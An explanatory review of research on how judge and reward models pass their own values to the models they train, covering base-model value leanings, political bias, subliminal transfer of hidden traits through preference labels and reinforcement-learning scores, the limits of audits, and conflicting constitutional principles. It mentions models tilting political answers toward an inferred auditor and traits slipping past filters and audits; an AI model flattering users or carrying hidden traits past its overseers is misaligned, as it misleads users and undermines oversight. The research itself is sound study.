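Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 2% of the time and Llama 40% of the time. The ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm is 3.0. But a meaningless token with a probability of one in $10^{15}$ under Gemma and one in $10^{9}$ under Llama has a log ratio of 13.8, although both models would almost never write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then scores $0.21 \times 3.0 = 0.63$, and the meaningless token scores practically zero. To check the method, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, and those words received the ten highest weighted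 scores.

In the real comparison of the two small models, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size.

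### How many labels it takes to remove the gap

The ten public reward models differed in their training as well as their base model. To isolate the effect of the base, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same labels and settings, and saved a copy of each every 1,000 steps.

When the Gemma-based and Llama-based models were trained on 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved copies, then stabilised without closing. The labels brought the models closer together, with the Gemma-based model raising its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raising its scores for communion words such as "families".

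They also varied the amount and source of the data. The source made little difference, but the amount did.

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrowed early, then remained |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mitigated |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, with a regularised method | More than 630,000 | Remained, and was large |

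About 100,000 pairs were therefore enough for one combination of base models but not for another. The Qwen-based model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. With the Skywork data, its gap from the others seemed, if anything, to widen during training.

The last row covers reward models trained by other researchers. Their method keeps the part of the network that predicts words and penalizes the model for losing its ability to write text. Preserving that ability may also preserve the base model's values. Both the method and the data differed from those in the controlled runs, so this result does not show that 630,000 ordinary pairs would fail to close the gap.

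A developer using AI labels can easily collect more than 100,000 pairs, as Bai and colleagues did. But if the feedback model has a leaning similar to the reward model's, the extra labels could reinforce it. Closing the gap would not prove neutrality either, because these experiments only detect values on which base models differ. They would miss a leaning that Llama, Gemma and Qwen all share.

The reason identical labels leave a gap is not settled. One likely reason is that few pairs in an ordinary dataset pit personal freedom against family ties. Where the labels don't cover a choice, a reward model has to extrapolate from what its base model already associates with a good answer.

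The experiments also leave some doubt about which stage of training the values come from. The controlled runs started from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already trained to follow instructions, so the reward models could have inherited values from that stage too. The purely pretrained versions showed the same pattern in their word probabilities, which is evidence that the values come from pretraining. Training reward models directly from those versions would be a stronger test.

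### Longer answers and prompted judges

Reward models normally score answers much longer than one word. Christian and colleagues (2025) used a search algorithm to find high-scoring answers of several tokens, which again included "LOVE" and "LIFE". But they describe this search for a Gemma-based model, so it cannot show that the difference from Llama persists in longer text. The controlled runs also used models of only 2 and 3 billion parameters, and none of the experiments tested a language model prompted to act as a judge.

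In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) used full-length answers to test four prompted judges, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two Skywork reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to real users' questions. The two answers in each pair reflected opposite positions on an item from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. For example, for a question about whether family is important, one answer would put more weight on family than the other.

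All six models favoured secular answers when given no information about the user, such as answers that place less importance on God, national pride and authority. Their answers also leaned moderately toward self-expression, which in this survey means putting quality of life ahead of physical and economic security. Only 29% of the survey's roughly 94,000 respondents hold both secular and self-expression values, while 41% hold the opposite combination. The models' answers differed most on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people.

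This experiment extends the evidence of value leanings to longer text and to judges, but it does not test where the leanings come from. Every base model in the experiment leaned secular, so comparing base models would not reveal that leaning. GPT-4o may also have written the secular answers more persuasively, which would exaggerate the leaning.

Information about the user could partly override these defaults. Given a full profile of about 200 statements on the user's values, along with preferences about style, the best model chose the answer that fitted the user about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 got right with that information. The difficulty seems to be finding the relevant statements. When a user's values and preferred style pointed to different answers, all six models followed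 style more often.

### Political leanings

Political statements can test for values inherited from pretraining because the preference labels contain almost no political values. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics, matched for style and length. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

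The researchers then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets, covering subjects such as school science and facts from Wikipedia, and removed the small amount of political content they found. They started from three sizes of Pythia, an open model with no instruction training. The resulting reward model favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the preference was usually stronger in larger models.

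Instruction training cannot explain this result, so it complements the controlled runs with Llama and Gemma. Fulay and colleagues also checked whether the leaning came from phrasing shared by true and left-leaning statements. A simple model that counted short word sequences could account for the leaning on only one of the four datasets. They did not settle on a cause, but Christian and colleagues propose pretraining.

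But the reward models may not have copied opinions their base models already held. Earlier work cited by Fulay and colleagues found that models tend to lean further right before fine-tuning than after it. Pretraining may instead supply associations between ideas, so that rewarding accurate statements also raises the scores of political positions that tend to appear near accurate text. Scientific consensus on climate change does not fully explain the pattern, because the models trained on truth leaned furthest left on labour unions. They favoured the right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty.

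A different measure shows a less clearly left-wing bias. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, converted seven older reward models' scores for the options in American opinion surveys into percentages and compared these with real people's answers. The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education. They mostly agreed on which groups they matched better or worse, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The method may explain part of these results, because a reward model that scores all the options similarly produces an even spread of percentages, which will resemble any group whose members are divided. Describing a group in the prompt did not overcome the models' biases.

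The political leaning measured in language models' own answers also depends heavily on the test. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) found that models agreed with left-wing Swiss politicians on a policy questionnaire, but this agreement did not predict how nine leading models voted on 48 real referendums. Two of them voted no on 83% to 94% of proposals, whether progressive or conservative. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default but moved sharply to the right when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. A judge with the same tendency would give different labels depending on what the conversation revealed about the user.

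A judge model's political leaning doesn't necessarily distort every judgement it makes. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges with deliberately different leanings to rate how left- or right-wing other models' answers were, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.84 to 0.91. Choosing the better answer, however, leaves much more room for a judge's own values than describing an answer's politics does.

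### Do the values survive in trained models?

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses white lies to track a value through training. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that the speaker would rate one star out of five. The model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative and to being kind.

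Researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on each of two preference datasets, using both PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the labels without one. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Both models became more informative when trained on the dataset that stresses truthfulness and following instructions than on the one that stresses harmlessness. But Qwen continued to give more weight to information than Llama with either dataset.

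This resembles the early narrowing and lasting gap in the reward models, but here the base model itself becomes the trained model. PPO used the same reward model throughout, so the experiment does not show that values inherited by a reward model reach users. PPO brought all four combinations of model and dataset to a similar level on one measure, how informative the speaker wants to appear, while DPO left a gap between Qwen and Llama. The shared reward model may explain this, although the researchers trained for only one pass through the data.

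In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) emphasize more the stage between pretraining and preference labels, when a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tracked their positions on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. When a small Llama model imitated answers from real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Imitating a synthetic dataset raised it by only 0.01 and instead made the model more supportive of immigration. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly found that most safety-related properties of its Gemini models come from pretraining and imitation together, not from later reinforcement learning. The team warns against assuming the same of other models.

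Preference training on two standard datasets changed these positions less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, but some were substantial. For example, PPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.20. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually expressed similar values and differed mainly in style.

To test this, they made pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO then strongly increased the model's support for immigration when the labels favoured it, but moved the model only partway towards opposition when the labels opposed it. PPO still had almost no effect, probably because it penalises moving away from the starting model, and weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. A feedback model's values should therefore matter most when the two answers take different positions.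 In Bai and colleagues' method, one model writes both answers, so many pairs may differ too little in position for those values to have much effect.

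## How a feedback model's traits reach the model it trains

A feedback model that favours secular answers will label answers about religion differently from one that does not, and training on those labels can pass that leaning to the trained model. Experiments from 2026 show that, in small models, a leaning can also be passed on when neither the answers nor the labels mention it. The effects are mostly small, and the clearest ones appeared when the feedback model and the trained model began as the same model.

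These experiments build on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a language model, the "teacher", an instruction saying that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else. They then train a second copy of the original model, the "student", to imitate the lists, without giving it the instruction. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

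This is possible because a network uses the same weights for every task, so an instruction about owls can slightly change which numbers it writes. When a student with the same starting weights learns to copy those numbers, the changes to its weights can also make it favour owls. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theory that, under certain conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

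The effect depends heavily on how the student model is trained and tested. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a student trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. When asked about its favourite animal, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers if the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 13% if it used none. The paper also attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Feng and colleagues found the effect without LoRA, but agree that the same data can produce strong transfer under one training set-up and very little under another.

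### Labels on number lists

In subliminal learning, the teacher writes the training text, so a hidden pattern can easily get into it. A feedback model only picks between answers that another model wrote. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those choices are enough to transmit a hidden pattern, using Qwen 2.5 7B as both the judge and the trained model.

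1. The model, with no special instructions, writes five continuations of a list of numbers.
2. The judge computes the log-probability of each continuation twice, once with a neutral system prompt and once with a prompt saying that it loves cats.
3. The continuation whose log-probability rises most under the cat prompt becomes the preferred answer, and the one that rises least, or falls most, becomes the rejected answer.
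4. The researchers train the model on these pairs, then ask it many versions of a multiple-choice question about its favourite animal.

Suppose one list has a log-probability of −40.0 under the neutral prompt and −39.2 under the cat prompt, while another has −38.0 and −38.5. The first list is preferred because its log-probability rose by 0.8 while the other's fell by 0.5, even though the judge assigns the second list a higher probability under both prompts. Subtracting the neutral value removes nearly everything except the influence of the cat prompt.

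The researchers also trained a model on the same pairs with every label reversed, and a control model on a neutral judge's labels. The table gives the DPO results. The first two columns of figures show how much more each model favoured the animal than the control did.

| Judge's animal | Judge's labels | Reversed labels | Total difference | Questions on which the first model favoured the animal more than the second |
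| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 52% |

The preferences for cats and lions transferred clearly in both directions, but the preference for pandas hardly transferred at all. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the judge's initial preference for pandas was too weak. Compared with the control alone, labels moved the preference for lions more than subliminal learning with text did (9.51 against 1.40), but moved the preference for cats slightly less (5.47 against 6.52). Magistrali and colleagues report larger total effects than the text experiment for both animals, but their totals compare two models pushed in opposite directions, whereas the text experiment pushed only one.

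They also report that the effect can grow in a second round, in which the trained model writes new lists and the judge labels them. It grew when they trained the model to imitate the preferred lists, a method that had a weaker effect in the first round. With DPO, it shrank for all three animals, falling from 13.34 to 8.24 for cats.

The biggest limit is that the judge chose by subtracting its neutral opinion from its biased one, which a real feedback model does not do. In a further test, the judge read two lists, in both orders, and named the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". The comparison in the last column of the table then came out at 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the models trained on reversed labels usually favoured the animal more. The researchers concluded that the judge's preference for the animal had failed to transfer, and the results support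 this.

The result is not quite what no effect would produce, which is about 50% on average. But each percentage, including the 96% for lions, compares only one trained model with one other, and a small accidental difference between the two could shift the answers to nearly every question in the same direction. When the researchers used a judge that had already acquired its bias through training, and kept the biased prompt, they got 84% for lions, 62% for pandas and 2% for cats. Ordinary verdicts therefore transferred the bias weakly and inconsistently, even though the researchers told the judge to give its preferences instead of choosing the better answer.

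### Scores in reinforcement learning

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) came closer to current training practice and repeated each experiment many times. It used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The trained model writes eight answers to a prompt, and the judge scores each one. Training uses only these scores, not any text from the judge, to make answers that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

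The trained models were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and the judge was a copy of the same model, given a preference for one animal. The answers were lists of invented words or of numbers, and a rule blocked the animals' names. The researchers ran 48 experiments, one for each combination of the two models, two ways of giving the judge its preference (a prompt or fine-tuning), two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two experiments because the starting model broke the rules for the lists too often.

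The judge's score was the log-probability it assigned to the list. Kim and Choi subtracted nothing from this score, unlike Magistrali and colleagues, so the reward still included the judge's general preference for some lists over others. A log-probability is still different from the rating out of 10 that Lee and colleagues' feedback model gave, and the experiment does not show that such ratings carry hidden preferences.

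Training changes a model's preferences for many reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. Kim and Choi therefore trained models in pairs from the same starting point, one with a judge that loves warblers, say, and one with a judge that loves slugs. Let $B$ be the log of the ratio between the probabilities a model gives to "warbler" and to "slug", averaged over 40 test items. If $B_1$ belongs to the model with the warbler judge and $B_2$ to the model with the slug judge, the transfer is

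$$S=\frac{B_1-B_2}{2}$$

and the ratio of "warbler" to "slug" differs between the two models by a factor of $e^{2S}$.

In 17 of the remaining 46 experiments, the model moved toward its judge's animal by a statistically significant amount, after a correction that keeps the expected share of false positives to 5%. Kim and Choi also count an eighteenth, which just missed that threshold but met a looser one. Six of these 18 experiments used only numbers. In none of the 46 did the model move significantly away from its judge's animal.

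The average $S$ in those 18 experiments was 0.035, which gives a factor of $e^{0.07}\approx 1.07$. If the two names were equally likely under one model, the ratio under the other would be about 52 to 48. This overstates the typical effect, because experiments with larger estimates are more likely to reach significance. Across all 46 experiments, the average was about 0.014, which changes the ratio by roughly 3%.

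The effect is small, but there is good evidence that the judge's preference causes it. In two experiments, the researchers gave both models the average of the two judges' scores, which removes only the part of the scores that depends on the animal. Transfer fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one experiment and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, and neither of the lower values differs significantly from zero. The models still changed about as much overall as they did without averaging.

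### Four conditions for transfer

The preference has to pass through four stages, and Kim and Choi use them to explain why it often failed to arrive.

A trait must first affect the judge's scores to reach the trained model, as it did in 45 of the 46 experiments. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. They also favoured slightly larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal in the prompt, in a pattern unrelated to the animals' real sizes. Much of this effect comes from the animal's name being in the prompt, not from the affection the prompt expresses. In three of the six experiments where the researchers reworded the prompt, judges prompted to "hate" an animal still moved the trained model toward it. The researchers did not test written principles, but a principle that names a trait to discourage it might also shift scores in the trait's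 favour.

The scores must also favour answers that happen to move the trained model in the right direction. For each answer $c$, let $d(c)$ be half the difference between the two judges' scores, after adjusting them to the group's average and spread. Let $k(c)$ be how far making that answer more likely moves the model toward the warbler. The first training step then changes $S$ by approximately

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_c d(c)\,k(c)$$

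where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the warbler judge scores list X relatively high, with $d=0.1$, and list Y relatively low, with $d=-0.1$. If $k$ is 2 for X and −1 for Y, the sum is $0.2+0.1=0.3$ and the model moves toward warblers. If $k$ is −2 and 1 instead, the same scores move it toward slugs. Nothing about the lists' meaning decides which happens. Across 35 experiments, the correlation between this match and the eventual transfer was 0.49, so it helps to predict the outcome but leaves much unexplained.

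These pushes must then accumulate over 80 training steps. The model's answers change as it learns, and so does the effect of favouring one of them. In one experiment with elephants and tigers, the match between scores and model went from positive to slightly negative during training, and transfer ended at almost exactly zero. Chance also matters, since the results of individual pairs of runs varied by about 0.03 around their experiment's average, roughly twice the average transfer across all 46 experiments.

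Finally, the change must affect the model's answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 experiments and found a shift toward the judge's animal in two, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither shift is statistically significant after correcting for the 12 tests. A larger shift in $S$ did not guarantee a change in answers. An experiment with sloths and lemurs had twice the transfer of one with warblers and slugs, but only the second changed the model's choice. In the second experiment, the probability had moved to the capitalised singular name, which is how the model normally begins a direct answer.

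Animal preferences are harmless, so the researchers repeated the procedure with judges that prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers, each paired with a judge that prefers the opposite or a neutral style. They ran 12 experiments with 40 pairs of runs each. At the end of training, six experiments showed significant transfer, four toward the judge's trait and two away from it. The model's implied choice of how to describe its own manner shifted toward the judge's trait by at most one percentage point. The researchers tested the model by asking it about itself, so the results do not show that it became ruder to users.

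### Does the judge have to be the same model?

Kim and Choi repeated the animal experiments with other judges. Almost all of these judges showed the trait in their scores, but Kim and Choi found no transfer from any of them.

| Judge | Trait shows in the scores | Significant transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained model's own starting model | 45 of 46 | 18 of 46 |
| A model of similar size from the other family | 45 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
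| An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family | 46 of 46 | 0 of 8 |
| An 8-billion-parameter model from the other family | 44 of 46 | 0 of 8 |

The second condition explains the difference. Judges that are different models reward different lists even when they favour the same animal, and the correlation between their choices never exceeded 0.12. The lists the other judge preferred were therefore not especially likely to move the trained model toward the animal. Since a larger model from the same family also failed, the judge and the trained model may need to share a starting model, not just a family.

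Transfer may have occurred even where the experiments didn't detect it. For the other family's similar-sized judges, the average effect was 0.002, with a 95% interval up to about 0.005. An effect about a third as large as the comparable average for the model's own judge, 0.016, therefore remains possible. Evidence on the larger judges is limited because each trained models in only eight experiments.

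In subliminal learning experiments with text, transfer also did not need a shared starting point, but it was much weaker and rarer without one. Tang and colleagues trained small models to imitate number lists and compared them with controls. When teacher and student began as the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise among those students was 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, which has a different architecture, 14% of students did so, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

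*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a possible reason why traits transfer less to a different model. A prompt about an animal shifts a model's internal activity in a direction that is partly specific to that model. The model-specific part is what affects unrelated text, such as number lists, so another model has less to learn from that text.

Traits seem to pass between different models more easily when the feedback is more detailed. In another test by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probability for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But those probabilities cover the word "bear", and in a related test transfer fell sharply when the researchers excluded animal names. A preference label contains far less information, so this result is weak evidence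 about labels from an unrelated judge.

These findings give developers a reason not to use a copy of the model being trained as its judge. That arrangement is convenient, and similar ones are in use. Anthropic, for example, has Claude models rank possible responses to build training data for Claude. A judge from another model family should reduce the hidden transfer of traits, but it does nothing about open biases, such as a preference for long answers, which any model can learn from the labels. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which combines several judges to train models, warns that the trained models still inherit the biases that all the judges share. Its method also drops the answers on which the judges disagree most, which could remove cases where one judge correctly spotted a safety problem that the others missed. It therefore recommends auditing the trained models separately.

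### What an audit could detect

Reading the training text would have revealed the judge's animal in only one of Kim and Choi's 18 positive experiments. In that experiment, 13% to 18% of the early lists contained words that suggest slugs, such as "squishy" and "gooey", and the slug judge rewarded them. The other 17 results held up when the researchers excluded that experiment.

Number lists are an extreme case, and ordinary answers may reveal more about a model's preferences. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a biased teacher answered everyday instructions and a filter removed every answer that seemed to reveal its preference. Later investigators found that people and LLM judges could often still identify the preference from the remaining answers. The biased model wrote the text in those experiments. With preference labels, a reader would have to notice a pattern in the choice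 of winning answers, and every answer could look unbiased by itself.

Studying the judge's average behaviour is unlikely to help, because the part of the scores that all the judges share is 10 to 100 times larger than the part that depends on the animal. Kim and Choi instead propose a check that the developer runs before training. The developer gives the judge a trait and then its opposite, has both versions score the same sample of the model's answers, and calculates whether the difference between their scores would push the model toward the trait.

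The check worked fairly well for rudeness and the other manners. The three experiments with the weakest match showed no transfer at any point, and the other nine began to move in the predicted direction. The check was much less useful for predicting which animal experiments would end in significant transfer. A classifier based on the match was right 57% of the time, while always predicting no transfer would have been right 61% of the time.

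Testing the trained model may not reveal the judge's influence. The effects are so small that a developer who trains only one model cannot distinguish them from chance variation between runs, and sampled answers may not change at all. The result can also depend on the prompt, as it did for the wolf-loving student.

An unintended bias is even harder to find, because the developer must think of a trait before testing the judge for it. Developers can compare judges from different model families on the same answers without choosing traits in advance, but the judges will disagree for many reasons, and developers can't tell from the disagreements alone which ones would change the trained model.

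## Principles that conflict or leave the choice open

A constitution can keep a feedback model's own values out of a label only when its principles favour one answer. Suppose a user with no work experience wants to invent some on a résumé to get a job as a lawyer. In one answer, the assistant offers to help fix the résumé, while in the other it asks whether the problem is that the user hasn't done the things listed there. A principle about being helpful favours the first answer and a principle about the common good favours the second, so the label depends on which principle the feedback model gives more weight.

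The exchange comes from a public Anthropic dataset. The human labeller and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the challenging answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 chose the offer of help. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call labellers' latitude in such cases "discretion" and propose ways to measure it.

### Measuring discretion on ten answer pairs

Their method takes one principle at a time and asks which of the two answers follows it better. The verdict can be A, B or neither. Each pair of answers then falls into exactly one of three groups:

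- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and no principle favours the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different answers.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

The invented table below shows which answer each of three principles favours in ten pairs of answers, and which answer each of two labellers chose. A dash means the principle favours neither.

| Pair | Be helpful | Avoid harm | Refer to experts | Group | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 |
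| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | A | – | Consensus | A | A |
| 2 | – | B | B | Consensus | A | B |
| 3 | B | – | – | Consensus | B | B |
| 4 | – | – | – | Indifference | A | B |
| 5 | A | B | A | Conflict | B | B |
| 6 | B | A | B | Conflict | A | A |
| 7 | A | B | B | Conflict | B | A |
| 8 | B | A | A | Conflict | B | B |
| 9 | A | A | B | Conflict | B | B |
| 10 | A | B | – | Conflict | B | B |

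Arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs on which a labeller picks the answer the principles count against. Labeller 1 does this on pair 2, one of three consensus pairs, and so scores 33%. Labeller 2 scores 0%. Neither score includes pair 4, because no choice there can go against the principles.

Supremacy is how often a labeller sides with one principle over another when the two conflict. "Avoid harm" and "be helpful" favour different answers on pairs 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Labeller 1 sides with "avoid harm" on all but pair 8, so the supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is 4/5. By the same count, "avoid harm" has a supremacy of 2/3 over "refer to experts", which has a supremacy of 2/3 over "be helpful".

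Buyl and colleagues turn these shares into one ranking with the formula that reward models use for answers. They give each principle $c$ a priority $w_c$, choosing the priorities so that $\sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$ is as close as possible to the supremacy of $c$ over $c'$. The fit is exact for Labeller 1. If "be helpful" has priority 0, then "refer to experts" has $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and "avoid harm" has $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

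Discrepancy is the share of principle pairs that two labellers rank in opposite orders. Labeller 2 also puts "avoid harm" first, but favours "be helpful" over "refer to experts" on two of the three pairs where those principles conflict. The labellers therefore order one of the three principle pairs differently, a discrepancy of 33%. All of it comes from pair 7, the only conflict the labellers resolve differently, so rankings based on a few conflicts are fragile.

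### Twenty-one principles on two safety datasets

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to human labels from two public datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2,354 test pairs) and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University (16,422). They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that asked roughly 1,000 American adults what rules an AI should follow. GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured. The researchers gave it every pair in both orders and dropped the few verdicts that changed with the order.

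The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. That share depends on which principles are on the list, and some of them contradict each other. One puts the common good above individual preferences, and the next puts individual liberty above collective welfare.

Each of the 21 principles favoured neither answer on more than half of the pairs in both datasets. Bai and colleagues' method shows the feedback model one randomly drawn principle and offers only (A) and (B). With these principles and pairs, more than half of the labels would come from a principle that favours neither answer, so something other than the principle would have to decide them. Bai and colleagues wrote their own 16 principles for prompts that invite harm, so theirs probably applied more often.

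The next table gives the main results. Discrepancy is measured against the general human label, which marks the answer people judged better overall. PKU-SafeRLHF also has separate human labels for helpfulness and safety.

| Labeller | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy, PKU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, better overall | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
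| People, more helpful | – | 20.0% | – | 25.6% |
| People, safer | – | 14.0% | – | 32.1% |
| Reward model trained on the dataset (Llama 3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B after RLHF with that reward model | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

"Arbitrariness" is a harsh name for what the human labellers did, because nobody had shown them the 21 principles. Neither dataset comes with a full list of the principles behind it, and Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers follow their own intuitions about harm. A consensus can also rest on one marginal principle while the other 20 favour neither answer, and a labeller may have a good reason to disagree that isn't among the 21.

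The comparison with models is also uneven. The models could say that neither answer was clearly better, and the researchers counted only the pairs where the models chose one, whereas people always chose one. If people saw no difference on a fifth of the consensus pairs and picked at random, that alone would produce ten percentage points of arbitrariness.

The discrepancies are easier to interpret because two unrelated rankings would differ on about half of the principle pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o and Claude differed from the general human label about as much as people's own labels did when they were asked specifically about helpfulness or safety. The gap was wider on HH-RLHF. In the human labels there, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked highest, and helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked lowest. The three commercial models mostly ranked democracy, human rights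 and respect for non-Western views highest. The standard errors are around four to seven points, so small differences between models mean little.

Reward models learned the human ranking fairly well, but the language models trained with them did not. Llama's discrepancy on HH-RLHF was 69.0% before RLHF and 71.2% after. Buyl and colleagues conclude that discretion may not carry over from a reward model to a trained model. This is an odd way to test that, because RLHF changes which answers a model writes, and the researchers asked the model to compare two answers it had not written. Llama also went against the consensus on HH-RLHF more often than chance, which suggests that it did the comparison task badly.

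### GPT-4o checked against itself

GPT-4o's arbitrariness of under 1% shows only that its judgments are consistent with each other. Buyl and colleagues used its readings of the 21 principles to define the consensus, then compared its overall verdicts with that consensus, so it would score just as well if it misread a principle in the same way both times. They acknowledge this, and warn more generally that relying on GPT-4o may favour its perspective over the values people intended.

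The problem affects the human figures as well. Suppose GPT-4o gets the consensus wrong on a share $e$ of pairs, and people go against the true consensus on a share $d$. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured arbitrariness is

$$d(1-e) + e(1-d)$$

If the measured figure is 28.9%, $d$ is about 24% if GPT-4o is wrong on a tenth of pairs and about 15% if it is wrong on a fifth. The study doesn't measure $e$, so the true figure for people could be much lower than the published one.

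Having the feedback model check its own labels against the constitution is circular in the same way. The check can catch careless labels but not a consistent misreading, because the model would repeat the misreading when it checks.

Comparing how several models apply the same principle gives some idea of how much the result depends on interpretation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as rules of the form "Your response must...". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether answers from real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, the five models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in more than 85%.

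A conversation counts as a disagreement if even one of the five models dissents, which is a low threshold. If each model independently departed from the usual reading 13% of the time, at least one would do so in about half of the conversations. Some of the disagreement may also come from rewriting the principles as absolute rules. The original principles compare two answers, so two answers about a spreadsheet formula would tie on benefit to humanity. When the same principle is an absolute rule, each model has to decide whether an answer that never mentions humanity breaks the rule.

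The commercial models in Buyl and colleagues' study date from 2024, and the closest later studies measure somewhat different things. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had judges classify answers as accurate or not. Its 60 judge designs were right 96.5% of the time on average, but two designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of the ambiguous items. Better models may therefore agree on clear cases and still resolve unclear ones differently.

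*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) comes closer to a ranking of principles. It infers the values behind clinical decisions by physicians and language models. The models differed substantially from one another, but most fell within the range of variation among the physicians. A model that ranks principles differently from the average person may therefore still rank them as some competent person would.

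### Why principles do not apply themselves

These measurements depend on particular lists, datasets and models, but there is a more general argument that any constitution will leave some labels undecided. It draws on legal philosophy, where the comparable question is what a judge does when the law doesn't settle a case. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares language models to judges, since both have to extend general language and past examples to situations nobody described in advance. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) reaches a similar view through hermeneutics, the study of interpretation.

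1. People write principles before they see the cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described two handicaps in doing so: the writers don't know what facts will arise, and they haven't fully settled their own aims.
2. A general principle doesn't fix its own application. It can leave open which facts matter, how broadly to read it and how much it weighs against other principles. Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, held that principles have weight, whereas rules either apply or don't.
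3. In some cases, then, the list of principles is compatible with either label.
4. Training still needs a label, so something outside the list must decide. It could be the labeller's judgement, the instructions, a tie-breaking rule or the way the developer combines verdicts.
5. The label records only the winner. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) makes this point about human labels, since a single choice may rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons.

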